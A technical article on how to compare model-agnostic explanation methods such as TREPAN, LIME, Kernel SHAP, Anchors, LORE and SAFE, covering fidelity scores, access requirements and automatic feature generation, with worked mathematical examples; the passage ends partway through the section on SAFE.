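# Criteria for comparing model-agnostic explanation methods, with surrogate models as the main case

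## What a surrogate explanation is and how its fidelity is scored

In machine learning, a surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one so that people can read the simple one instead. The complicated model, called the black box, has learned from past examples to predict an outcome (such as how many claims a driver will file) from a set of features (such as the driver's age, the car's power and the postcode), but its formula is too large for anyone to follow. Surrogate models are one kind of model-agnostic explanation method. Model-agnostic methods work on any black box because they use only its inputs and outputs.

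There are many of these methods, and two of them can explain the same prediction differently, so anyone choosing among them needs criteria. Some criteria cover whether a method works on any model and any kind of data, whether it can build new readable features by itself, and how fast it runs. Others cover how closely its explanations match the black box (fidelity), how much they change from one run to the next, and whether they help the people who read them. Fidelity is the natural place to start because a surrogate is fitted to maximise it.

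### Why explain a model after training

One way around the problem is to train a glass-box model, meaning one simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with few terms. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar calls this interpretability by design and contrasts it with post-hoc interpretation, which begins after training. Post-hoc interpretation is attractive when the black box predicts better than any available glass-box model. It also lets a team switch black boxes and keep using the same kind of small tree to explain them. But some post-hoc explanations are themselves models of a model, which Molnar thinks may make them less suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions.

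Some systems don't need explaining. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, give the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where algorithms have run for years without explanations because engineers understand the problem well and can describe it precisely. A criminal risk assessment tool does need explaining, because it should be fair and fairness is hard to write into a training objective.

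Accuracy on held-out data can mislead even when the goal is clear. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it correctly classified 94% of the posts held out from training. An explanation of a single prediction showed that it depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. Although the accuracy figure was correct, it was a poor guide to how well the classifier would do on other text.

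### Global surrogates, fidelity and accuracy

A global surrogate imitates the black box over the whole range of its inputs. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes how to build one for car insurance pricing in three steps: training the black box, recording its predictions on a dataset, and training a readable model with those predictions as its target. Ordinary training would use observed outcomes as the target.

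An early version, TREPAN, dates from the mid-1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik grew decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions that end in a predicted class) to reproduce the classifications of small neural networks. Ordinary tree-growing runs short of examples towards the bottom of the tree, because every question divides the remaining data. A trained network can label any number of new inputs, so TREPAN generated artificial cases consistent with the answers already given on a branch and queried the network for their classes. A query is one call to the black box for a prediction. TREPAN considered at least 1,000 cases, real and artificial, before choosing each question, and stopped at 15 questions per tree to keep the result readable.

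Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate reproduces the black box. When the predictions are classes, it is the share of inputs to which both models give the same label. When they are numbers, the common measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i)-\bar f\right)^2},$$

where $f$ is the black box, $g$ the surrogate and $\bar f$ the average of the black box's predictions. A value of 1 means exact reproduction, and a surrogate that always answered $\bar f$ would score 0. The true outcome appears nowhere in the formula. Comparing predictions with the true outcome gives accuracy, a separate quantity, and Craven and Shavlik measured both on test data:

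| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained on the true labels (C4.5) | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Only in the promoter row were the TREPAN trees right more often than they agreed with the network, which can only happen if some of the disagreements fell on cases the network got wrong. For a two-class problem, a surrogate with fidelity $\varphi$ to a black box of accuracy $a$ has an accuracy between $a+\varphi-1$ and $1-|a-\varphi|$. With the promoter figures, that range is 76.3% to 95.1%, so the fidelity score alone does not narrow down the surrogate's accuracy much.

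The two scores can also rank surrogates in opposite orders. In *When stakes are high*, Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020) built readable substitutes for a black box that predicts motor insurance claims, using six datasets. On one of them, with 67,856 policyholders, a plain linear surrogate had an R² of 0.89, against 0.86 for their own generalized linear model (a linear formula adapted here to counts). Yet on the real claims, the linear surrogate's error was 0.22% above the black box's, and their model's was only 0.10% above. This is probably because they fitted the plain surrogate to the black box's predictions and their own model to the actual claims. An insurer that wants to use the readable model should care more about the error on real claims. For someone who wants to know what the black box does, only fidelity matters, as Molnar argues in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*.

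What their model took from the black box was a grouping of feature values, which came from partial dependence. The partial dependence of a prediction on feature $j$ is the average prediction after setting that feature to a chosen value $v$ in every row of the data and leaving the other features as they are:

$$\bar f_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(v, x^{(i)}_{-j}\right),$$

where $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for the other features of row $i$. Repeating this for many values of $v$ gives a curve. Henckaerts and colleagues merged values at similar heights on the curve, so that 41 makes of car, for instance, became 11 groups. Partial dependence describes one feature at a time and is not itself a surrogate for the whole black box. Averaging can also hide a great deal: for $f = x_1x_2$, with $x_2$ averaging zero in the data, the curve for $x_1$ is flat, although $x_1$ affects almost every prediction.

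A fidelity score also depends on the surrogate's size and the data used for scoring. In the simulations of *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023), R² rose with the number of leaves, the end points of the tree, so a score is hard to interpret without the tree's size. *SAILS* (2026), which fits smooth surrogate curves to a black box's feature effects, reports R² values of 0.999 and above on the data used for fitting. It adds that such scores cannot detect overfitting, where a surrogate has matched quirks of its sample and would do worse on new inputs. Scoring on held-out inputs can detect this, and labelling them only requires querying the black box.

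### LIME, a local surrogate

A small tree or a short formula can rarely imitate a complicated black box on all inputs. A local surrogate imitates it only in a neighbourhood, a weighted set of inputs around the case being explained. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the paper with the newsgroup classifier.

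Molnar's chapter *LIME* describes a spam filter that gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. LIME first restates the comment in an interpretable representation, meaning the readable features that the explanation will use. Here that is a row of seven ones, one per word (counting the smiley), whatever the filter uses internally. With images, the ones would stand for patches of the picture. LIME then perturbs the comment by switching random entries to zero, which deletes those words, and runs the filter on each altered version. In the variations Molnar lists, the filter gives a spam probability of 0.99 whenever "channel!" is present and 0.17 whenever it is missing. LIME weights each variation by its closeness to the original, so a version missing one of the seven words gets 0.86 and a version missing three gets 0.57. Finally, it fits a linear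 model to the weighted results, using only a few of the words. "Channel!" gets a large positive coefficient and "visit" gets zero. Such a coefficient is an attribution, a number that measures how much one feature contributed to one prediction.

In general form, LIME looks through a class $G$ of readable models for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

The first term is the loss, the amount by which $g$ misses the black box near $x$, and the second is a penalty on complexity. For linear models Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error,

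$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\left(f(z)-g(z')\right)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

where $z$ is a perturbed input, $z'$ its row of ones and zeros, and $D$ a measure of distance. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The penalty is cruder than the formula suggests. It is zero as long as $g$ uses at most $K$ features and infinite beyond that, so the user fixes the complexity in advance and LIME minimises only the loss. Because finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, LIME first selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that drives the less useful coefficients to zero, and then refits the survivors by ordinary weighted least squares.

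Good local fidelity does not imply good global fidelity, since a feature that determines the prediction for one case may have little effect on average. Global fidelity guarantees local fidelity only when the global match is perfect. A global surrogate with an R² of 0.9 over a whole dataset can still be badly wrong in a small region of the data.

### Kernel SHAP and Shapley values

Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's kernel and penalty by judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for the choices that would give the coefficients a fixed meaning, and took that meaning from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In this setting the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Reveal the features one at a time in some order and note how far the expected prediction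 moves as each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average movement over all possible orders. With $M$ features in a set $N$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right],$$

where $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those features precede $i$ in a random order.

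*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the product $f = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$ as an example. If an unknown feature takes the value 0, neither feature raises the output alone, and each is credited with ½. If the reference point is $(1,0)$ instead, $x_1$ is credited with nothing and $x_2$ with the full 1. Both attributions are correct, because they compare $(1,1)$ with different reference points. With real data, a common choice is to fill in the unknown features from a reference dataset, as though they were independent of the known ones.

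The formula runs over all subsets of the features, and their number doubles with every feature added. Lundberg and Lee proved that the same values come out of a linear fit in LIME's form, provided one drops the penalty and weights each row of ones and zeros by

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of ones. With four features, rows with one or three ones get weight ¼ and rows with two get ⅛. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the original input; these are symmetric, and highest for rows that are nearly full or nearly empty. The completely full and completely empty rows have infinite weight, which in practice forces the surrogate to match the black box exactly at both. Kernel SHAP carries out this regression on a sample of the rows, so its coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) places the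 result in an older line of work on fitting additive models to games, where other weightings lead to other recognisable coefficients.

A surrogate can match the model exactly when all features are switched on or all are off, and still be wrong when only some are on. For the product above, with unknown features set to 0, the surrogate gives ½ when exactly one feature is on, but the true value is 0. Correct Shapley values can therefore come from a surrogate that fits the model rather badly.

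### How the neighbourhood and the features change the score

A one-feature example shows how much a local fidelity score depends on the set-up. Suppose the black box is $f(x)=x^2$ and the case to explain is $x=1$, where the curve has slope 2. We draw samples from a normal distribution centred at 1 with standard deviation $s$, query $f$ on each, and fit a straight line by least squares with equal weights. According to its software documentation, LIME can sample around the instance for tabular data, but by default it centres the samples on the mean of the training data. Weighting the samples with an exponential kernel centred at 1 would have essentially the same effect as making $s$ smaller.

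Write $x = 1+sZ$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Then $f = 1+2sZ+s^2Z^2$. The last term is uncorrelated with $Z$, so the best line has slope 2 whatever $s$ is. The variance of $f$ is $4s^2+2s^4$, of which the line accounts for $4s^2$, and therefore

$$R^2 = \frac{4s^2}{4s^2+2s^4} = \frac{2}{2+s^2}.$$

| Standard deviation $s$ | Fitted slope | R² | Line's value at $x=1$ (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
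| 0.5 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 5 |

In every row, a reader would learn that the prediction rises by about 2 per unit of $x$, yet the score drops from 0.89 to 0.33. The low score correctly shows that the line approximates the curve poorly over a wide range, but it is not a good measure of how accurate the slope is at $x = 1$. The score is also easy to raise. For any smooth black box whose slope at the point is not zero, shrinking the neighbourhood pushes R² towards 1, but the explanation then applies to a smaller range of inputs.

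The other way to raise the score is to add a feature to the surrogate. With $x^2$ as well as $x$, the linear fit reproduces the black box exactly and R² is 1 for every $s$, but the reader then has to interpret a squared term. Two fidelity scores are comparable only if the surrogates use the same neighbourhood and the same permitted features.

The steady slope is specific to the parabola. For $f(x)=x^3-6x$, again at $x=1$, the fitted slope is $3s^2-3$, which is −2.25 at $s=0.5$ and +9 at $s=2$, so widening the neighbourhood reverses the explanation. Molnar shows the same kind of reversal when LIME's kernel width changes, and considers the choice of neighbourhood LIME's biggest problem with tabular data. The software's default width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and Molnar can find no reason for that figure. The lecture slides *Interpretable Machine Learning*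 point out that in a narrow neighbourhood few sampled points carry any weight, and the surrogate may fit noise.

### Properties of methods and properties of explanations

Fidelity thus belongs to a particular explanation, made with particular settings. Molnar separates properties of explanations, such as fidelity, stability and comprehensibility, from properties of the method that produced them, such as the range of models it can handle and its computational complexity. LIME works on any classifier because it uses only inputs and outputs, and we can know this before running it. The R² of a LIME explanation can be computed only after the fit, and it may be 0.9 for one customer and 0.3 for the next. Computation time depends mostly on the method, but also on the model being explained. LIME by default uses 5,000 perturbed samples for a table row, whatever the model, but the time each query takes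 depends on the model.

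## Classifying methods by design: model-agnosticism and domain independence

Readers can check some criteria from an explanation method's description alone, such as which black boxes it works on and which kinds of data it accepts. Researchers have been listing such criteria since the 1990s, when they typically explained small neural networks with sets of if-then rules.

### Lists of criteria since 1995

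Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed five criteria for rule-extraction methods in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995):

- expressive power, meaning the kind of rules a method produces (Boolean, fuzzy or first-order logic, for instance)
- translucency, meaning how much of the network's internal structure the method uses
- portability across network architectures and training procedures
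- the quality of the rules
- the computational complexity of the extraction

Translucency separates decompositional methods, which extract rules for each hidden and output unit, from pedagogical methods such as TREPAN, which learn rules from the network's inputs and outputs alone. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) ranks translucency as the most important criterion because it defines the approach an algorithm takes. Translucency also largely determines portability, since a method that doesn't use the hidden units can't depend on how they are arranged. Such a method might still require a modified network or a special training regime, which *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) classes as constrained portability.

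Rule quality is a different sort of criterion because it cannot be determined from a method's design. Andrews and colleagues divided it into accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) repeats the definition of consistency, which is that rules extracted under different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) criticises the five-part scheme for overlap, especially the strong dependency between expressive power and quality. This criticism is fair because a richer rule language allows a closer match to the network but usually makes the rules harder to read.

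In 2016, the year LIME appeared, the position paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin) made portability the main requirement. It argued for separating the explanation from the model because this gives three kinds of flexibility. Developers can use whichever model predicts best. They can also fit the explanation to its reader, since readers differ in how much detail they can handle. The paper cites one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. Finally, the explanation can use different features from the model. Many text classifiers work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences, but LIME can still explain their predictions in terms of individual words.

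In one example, two sentiment classifiers, a logistic regression on single words and a neural network on sentence embeddings, were given the sentence "This is not bad." LIME explained both predictions with the same kind of bar chart of word weights. For the neural network, "not" and "bad" each got a positive weight, although only the combination made the sentence positive. The shared format makes very different models comparable, but a reader of the chart could easily conclude that the network treats "bad" as praise.

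Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, gathered criteria from the literature into a form that a method's developers can fill in, covering functional, operational, usability, safety and validation properties. The form distinguishes three degrees of portability, which Sokol and Flach credit to work on perturbation-based explanations by Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018). A model-agnostic method works with any model family, a class-specific method with one family (such as linear models), and a model-specific method with only one particular model. Sokol and Flach also want each sheet to state whether it describes the algorithm or the software, because an implementation can lose properties that the algorithm has in theory. In their own sheet for LIME, for example, the entry on applicable models describes LIME as model-agnostic and able to work with any predictive model, but adds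 that the official software can explain a classifier only if the classifier outputs probabilities.

The most recent list is in an international technical specification, TS 6254, which distinguishes two meanings of "black box" (ISO/IEC, 2025). A closed box gives programmatic access only to its outputs, while an opaque box has no structure that people can read. For example, a neural network with millions of published weights is opaque but not closed, and a small decision tree behind a company's web service is the reverse. Users have to choose a model-agnostic method only when the box is closed. The specification's technical constraints include a method's genericity and its transparency requirements. These two seem much like the portability and translucency of 1995.

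### What access a model-agnostic method needs

Methods that use only a black box's inputs and outputs still differ in which ones they require. Most of the differences are in whether a method needs a numerical score, such as a probability, or only a class label; whether it needs data, and if so which data; and whether it needs to query the black box on artificial inputs.

Labels carry less information than probabilities. In the spam example, deleting "channel!" lowered the probability of spam far enough to change the label. If the probability had fallen only to 0.60, the filter would have labelled every altered comment as spam, and a linear surrogate fitted to the labels would have given every word a coefficient of zero. Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2019) state in *bLIMEy* that a local surrogate is meaningful only if the sampled inputs receive more than one class or clearly different probabilities.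 They also point out that a surrogate can be a classifier trained on labels. LIME therefore needs probabilities because of its choice of surrogate, and a user who has only labels can recode them as probabilities of 0 and 1. The same recoding works for Kernel SHAP, with the same loss of information.

Two other methods need only labels by design. Anchors, a later method from LIME's authors, explains a prediction with a rule that is sufficient to keep it in place. Suppose $A$ is a rule that holds for the case $x$, such as "the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad'", and $z$ is a randomly perturbed input. The rule's precision and coverage are

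$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr\left(f(z)=f(x)\mid A(z)\right), \qquad \text{cov}(A)=\Pr\left(A(z)\right).$$

Anchors looks for a rule with precision above a threshold, such as 95%, and as much coverage as possible. It uses the black box only to label each $z$, and compares that label with the label of $x$.

LORE (local rule-based explanations) fits a small decision tree around the case. It creates the neighbourhood with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters inputs and keeps the most useful ones. The resulting neighbourhood contains both inputs with the same label as the case and inputs with a different one. The case's path through the tree gives a rule for the prediction, and nearby paths that end in another label describe changes that would reverse it. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, count both LORE and Anchors as variants of LIME, although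 they say that Anchors changes every step of the procedure. Anchors does not really fit a surrogate, so it seems to belong with direct generation in Burkart and Huber's division between surrogate fitting and direct generation of explanations.

None of these methods needs true outcomes, but most need some input data. TREPAN uses the network's training examples to estimate how each feature is distributed. Kernel SHAP needs reference values for the features it treats as unknown. For tables, LIME calculates the spread of each feature from a whole dataset, but for a text or an image it can work from the single case. An outside auditor with access to a prediction service but no customer records could therefore use LIME on the service's text classifier. To use it on a credit model, the auditor would first need a representative sample of customers.

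The need to query a black box with artificial inputs is easy to overlook because research software almost always accepts them, but a deployed system may not. An insurer's pricing service, for example, might accept only a policy number and look up the remaining features itself, or it might reject a 19-year-old with 15 years of driving experience. LIME, Kernel SHAP, Anchors, LORE and TREPAN all need predictions for artificial inputs, whereas an ordinary global surrogate can be trained on a log of past inputs and predictions, even if the black box is no longer running.

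Methods that share the label "agnostic" can differ in what they require from the user. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) label 14 methods "agnostic" in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*. One of them is LOCO (leave one covariate out), which measures how much the prediction error grows without a given feature. In its original form, LOCO retrains the model without that feature. This works for any type of model, but the user needs the training procedure, the training data and the true outcomes, so someone who can only query a finished model can't use it.

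### Readable features for each kind of data

Domain independence is harder to establish by design than model-agnosticism. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) describe surrogate explainers as domain-independent because they work with text, tables and images. They also note that the user usually provides the mapping from the original data to the interpretable representation. Domain independence therefore depends on someone first designing suitable features for each kind of data.

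The bLIMEy framework of Sokol and colleagues divides a local surrogate method into three modules: the interpretable representation, the sampling of altered inputs, and explanation generation, which fits the readable model. Only explanation generation can stay the same for every kind of data. Text and images require an interpretable representation, and sampling has to take place within it because random pixels or characters would be meaningless. For tables, the representation is optional, and the sampler can work on the original features.

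Text is the easiest case because words can simply be deleted. Part of an image can't be, so LIME paints over a patch, by default with the patch's average colour. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach tested this approach on a photograph that a neural network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. The image was divided into 11 patches, and LIME gave the two most important ones weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. With only the most important patch visible, the network still gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%. Restoring the second patch raised this to 81%, an increase of 4 percentage points, whereas the linear surrogate implied an increase of about 30.

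Part of the problem is the colour LIME uses to hide patches. Average colours preserve many of the edges between patches and hardly change a patch that is already nearly uniform, so the network may still recognise what LIME was meant to hide. When Sokol and Flach used solid black instead, with the same photograph, network and visible patch, the network's top two predictions became chihuahua and Siberian husky. Saying that LIME "works on images" therefore assumes a choice of patches and colour, either of which can change the explanation.

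For tabular data, LIME by default divides each numerical feature into ranges. Suppose the case being explained has $x_1=4$ and $x_2=2$, the ranges for $x_1$ are below 2, from 2 to 7, and 7 or above, and those for $x_2$ are below 0 and 0 or above. LIME keeps only the two ranges that contain the case, $2\le x_1<7$ and $x_2\ge0$, and records whether each sampled row falls inside each of them. The coefficient for $x_1$ therefore compares values between 2 and 7 with all other values. It does not show whether a rise from 4 to 5 would matter, which many readers would expect to learn from a coefficient.

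The ranges also add randomness. The black box needs an actual number for $x_1$, so LIME has to draw one at random from a range such as 2 to 7. Sokol and colleagues describe a draw from a normal distribution fitted to each range and clipped at its edges, while Sokol and Flach's fact sheet for LIME describes a uniform draw. The two publications share two authors and appeared only months apart, yet their descriptions of the same software differ, so a classification by design should name the version it describes. The bLIMEy paper suggests sampling the original features first and converting them to ranges afterwards, which makes the extra draw unnecessary. A surrogate tree can choose its own ranges, and SAFE, a method for automatic feature generation, derives them from the black box.

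Tables also need readable columns, because a table's ranges are only as readable as its columns, according to the fact sheet for LIME. For text and images, the representation supplies readable features whatever the model uses. Most people can understand a range of "room temperature", but not a range of the squared sum of a room's temperature and height, and better software would not change this.

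### What LIME's variants had to change

The variants of LIME give some idea of how much redesign a new kind of data requires. Knab and colleagues split LIME into four steps: generating features, generating samples, fitting the surrogate and presenting the explanation. They record which steps each variant changes and what kind of data it is for. Of the 48 variants they list, nine handle text, tabular data and images without modification, 38 handle a single kind of data, and one handles images paired with questions about them.

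Ten of the variants are for data that the original LIME did not cover: time series, audio, graphs and the image-question pairs. Eight of those ten change the feature-generation step, compared with 5 of the 21 variants for tables, as one would expect from the bLIMEy decomposition. For example, audioLIME first separates a music recording into sources such as piano, vocals and drums, so that the explanation can consist of sounds people can listen to. GraphLIME treats the nodes of a graph as features. The variants for tables mostly change how LIME draws its samples or fits its surrogate.

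A model's output can also require a redesign of the explanation method. SurvLIME explains models that predict the survival of a patient or machine as a curve of probabilities over time. A linear model that predicts a single number cannot represent this curve, so SurvLIME uses a Cox model, the standard regression for survival times, as its surrogate. The input data are ordinary tables, so classifying methods by data type alone would miss this difference in output.

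These counts are only as reliable as the classification behind them. Knab and colleagues call a variant universal within its kind of data if its publication mentions no limitations, and they acknowledge that they could not check every such claim because about half of the publications came without code. Their domain labels have a similar weakness, since they mark a variant as specific to healthcare if it was tested only there. DLIME has this label, but its distinctive step, clustering the training data and sampling from the nearest cluster, is not specific to medicine. The label records where people have tested the method, which may be a small part of where it can be used.

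Some of the survey's entries look wrong. It classifies LIMEtree as a method for tabular data, although the *LIMEtree* paper's experiments are on image classification. It classifies bLIMEy the same way, although the accompanying software can recreate LIME for tables, text and images. Reading descriptions is faster than running experiments, but readers make mistakes, particularly with dozens of similarly named methods.

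### Six methods compared

The following table applies the access conditions to six methods, including an ordinary global surrogate in the form of a plain tree.

| Method | Explanation | Output needed from the black box | Data needed | Artificial inputs | Kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | One tree for the whole model | Labels | Training inputs | Yes | Tables |
| Plain global tree | One tree for the whole model | Labels or scores | Inputs with recorded predictions | No | Tables |
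| LIME | Feature weights for one prediction | Scores in the official software | For tables, feature statistics; for text and images, only the case | Yes | Tables, text, images |
| Kernel SHAP | Estimated Shapley values for one prediction | Scores | Reference values or rows | Yes | Tables; text and images after grouping into words or patches |
| Anchors | A sufficient rule for one prediction | Labels | For tables, sample rows; for text and images, a way of replacing parts | Yes | Tables, text, images |
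| LORE | A rule for one prediction, with rules for changing it | Labels | Feature distributions | Yes | Tables |

All six methods are model-agnostic, so this criterion does not help anyone choose between them. Craven and Shavlik already presented TREPAN as generally applicable in the 1990s, and this is accurate, since nothing in the algorithm requires the black box to be a neural network. The methods do differ in the access they need to the black box. A team with only a log of past decisions can use the plain global tree and none of the others. If the black box accepts any query but returns only labels, TREPAN, Anchors and LORE run as designed, while LIME and Kernel SHAP need the labels recoded as numbers.

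The entries under "Kinds of data" describe the usual form of each method and could change. For example, LORE's tree could use LIME's image patches, which in the bLIMEy scheme would mean replacing one module. Global trees are harder to adapt to images because patch 3 in one photograph has no relation to patch 3 in the next. Someone would first have to define concepts that apply to every picture, such as "contains a wheel", to give the tree stable features.

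An entry in this table establishes only that the method can be run. Consider a black box with two on-off features that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise, and a case with both on. Switching off either feature changes the output from 0 to 1. LIME needs only four queries to cover every possible input:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
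| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a wide kernel, which weights the rows almost equally, the average output is ½ whether $x_1$ is on or off, and the same holds for $x_2$. The linear surrogate therefore gives both features a coefficient of zero and has an R² of zero. Kernel SHAP also gives $x_1$ a Shapley value of 0 if unknown features count as off, because revealing $x_1$ first raises the output by 1 and revealing it second lowers the output by 1.

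Anchors does well on the same case. The rule "both features are on" has a precision of 1 and, if each feature is on half the time, a coverage of ¼. The rule "$x_1$ is on" has a precision of only ½, so Anchors would reject it. A tree with two levels of questions can also represent this black box exactly. If the black box instead added up its features, LIME's linear surrogate would be exact, while a tree would need a separate leaf for every distinct total. These methods are all equally model-agnostic, but each suits some models better than others, and experiments with known answers confirm that performance varies with the type of model.

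### What model-specific methods gain

Access to a model's internals can make explanations faster to compute, more exact, or both. According to Carrillo and colleagues, model-agnostic methods can be slow when the model is complex or has many features, and their explanations vary with the sample of inputs. Reading the weights of a linear model directly from its formula avoids both problems, whereas LIME would use thousands of queries to approximate them.

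The gain is larger for complicated models. TreeExplainer, which Carrillo and colleagues class as specific to decision trees, calculates Shapley values from the branches of the trees, without sampling subsets of features as Kernel SHAP does. For neural networks, integrated gradients and several related methods use backpropagation, which computes how sensitive the output is to every weight during training. Applied to the inputs, it gives the slope of the prediction with respect to every input in a single backward pass. A model-agnostic method that changed one input at a time would need at least one query per input, and a small colour photograph has more than 100,000 numerical inputs.

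Internals also hold information that no set of queries can recover. One program might calculate $x_1^2-x_2^2$ by squaring both numbers and subtracting, and another by multiplying $x_1-x_2$ by $x_1+x_2$. Their outputs agree on every input, so every model-agnostic method must treat them as the same model. Often this doesn't matter, as when a customer wants to know whether a higher income would have changed a loan decision, but it does matter to an engineer looking for the faulty step in a calculation. ISO/IEC draw a similar distinction between a rationale, which is the information on which the system based its decision, and a justification, which is information sufficient to reach the decision, with no assumption about what the system used. A surrogate's rule that reproduces a decision is a justification in this sense. Queries can add evidence about which inputs affect the black box's output,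 but not about the steps that produce it.

Ribeiro and colleagues argue for model-agnosticism but acknowledge three drawbacks. Some legal or ethical settings may require an exact explanation, in which case a black box may be unacceptable however good its surrogate. Local explanations of the same model can also seem to contradict one another, because a flexible model may use the same feature differently for different customers. Finally, explanations are harder to act on without access to the model. A reader who spots a useless feature can ask the developers to remove it and retrain the model, but more detailed corrections are easier to build into a model whose structure is open.

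The strongest argument for model-agnostic methods is that they still work when the model changes. A company that compares its current random forest with a new neural network needs the same kind of explanation for both. TreeExplainer can't explain the network, and gradient-based methods can't explain the forest, because its output is a step function with a slope of zero almost everywhere. If the company switches models after relying on a model-specific method, it has to replace the method and may have to retrain the people who read its explanations. Where the model family is settled and the internals are available, this advantage matters little, and a team that uses a model-agnostic method gives up speed and exactness for flexibility it won't use.

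## Benchmarks of automatic feature generation

An explanation can describe a black box only in terms of the explanation's own features. If a car insurer's black box sets higher prices for drivers under 25, a surrogate whose only age feature is "32 or younger" can't reproduce that rule. Some methods therefore build new readable features automatically, usually ranges of values or groups of categories. A method's description can show that it builds features but not how good they are, so researchers have mostly used benchmarks to test them. They run simple models with and without the new features on many datasets and compare how well the models predict.

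### Ranges in LIME and localModel

For tabular data, LIME divides numerical features into ranges without using the black-box model. The R version cuts each feature at its quartiles, according to R4DS's *9.5 Code Examples in R*, so each range holds a quarter of the rows. Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues (2019), in *SAFE ML*, say that LIME selects among features but cannot extract new interpretable ones.

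Suppose the insurer's black box predicts a cost of 900 for drivers under 25 and 500 for everyone else, and the lowest quartile of age ends at 32. To explain the prediction for a 23-year-old, LIME compares ages up to 32 with all higher ages. If 40% of the sampled ages in the lower range are under 25, the average prediction there is 0.4 × 900 + 0.6 × 500 = 660. If the samples are weighted equally, the surrogate attributes 160 to the driver's age, but the black box adds 400 for drivers under 25.

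The R package localModel, by Biecek and Staniak (2021), is a variant of LIME that derives its feature ranges from the black box's predictions. ModelOriented's *Methodology behind localModel package* describes the procedure. For a numerical feature, localModel varies that feature alone for the case being explained and records the black box's predictions. It then fits a decision tree at most two levels deep to the resulting curve. The range that contains the case becomes an on-off feature, and all other values become the baseline. In the example, the tree would cut at 25, and the attribution would be close to 400. For a categorical feature, a tree with a single split divides the categories into two groups, using predictions for the whole dataset.

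After that, localModel works much like LIME, except that it draws the black box's actual input values from rows of the original data in the matching group.

Varying a feature for a single case can reveal effects that an average hides. For the product $f=x_1x_2$, the curve of average predictions for $x_1$ (its partial dependence) can be flat, but for a case with $x_2=3$ the prediction rises by 3 per unit of $x_1$, so localModel's tree can split on $x_1$.

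### How SAFE builds features

SAFE (surrogate assisted feature extraction), the method that Gosiewska and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds features for a whole dataset:

1. Train a flexible model, such as boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees.
2. For each numerical feature, compute the flexible model's partial dependence curve.
3. Cut the feature at change points, where the level of the curve shifts, and turn each range into an on-off feature.
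4. For each categorical feature, compare the flexible model's predictions for the different categories, and merge categories with similar predictions by hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest groups step by step.
5. Fit a glass-box model, such as logistic regression, to the new features and the true outcomes.

A penalty $\lambda$ controls the number of cuts. In a common form of change-point detection, the algorithm divides the curve's points into segments $S_1,\dots,S_K$ so as to minimise

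$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{v\in S_k}\left(\bar f_j(v)-m_k\right)^2+\lambda(K-1),$$

where $m_k$ is the average height of segment $k$. Each additional cut must reduce the squared error by more than $\lambda$. On a curve of 50 points with a single step of height $d$ in the middle, one cut reduces the error by $12.5d^2$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the algorithm therefore ignores steps lower than 0.2.
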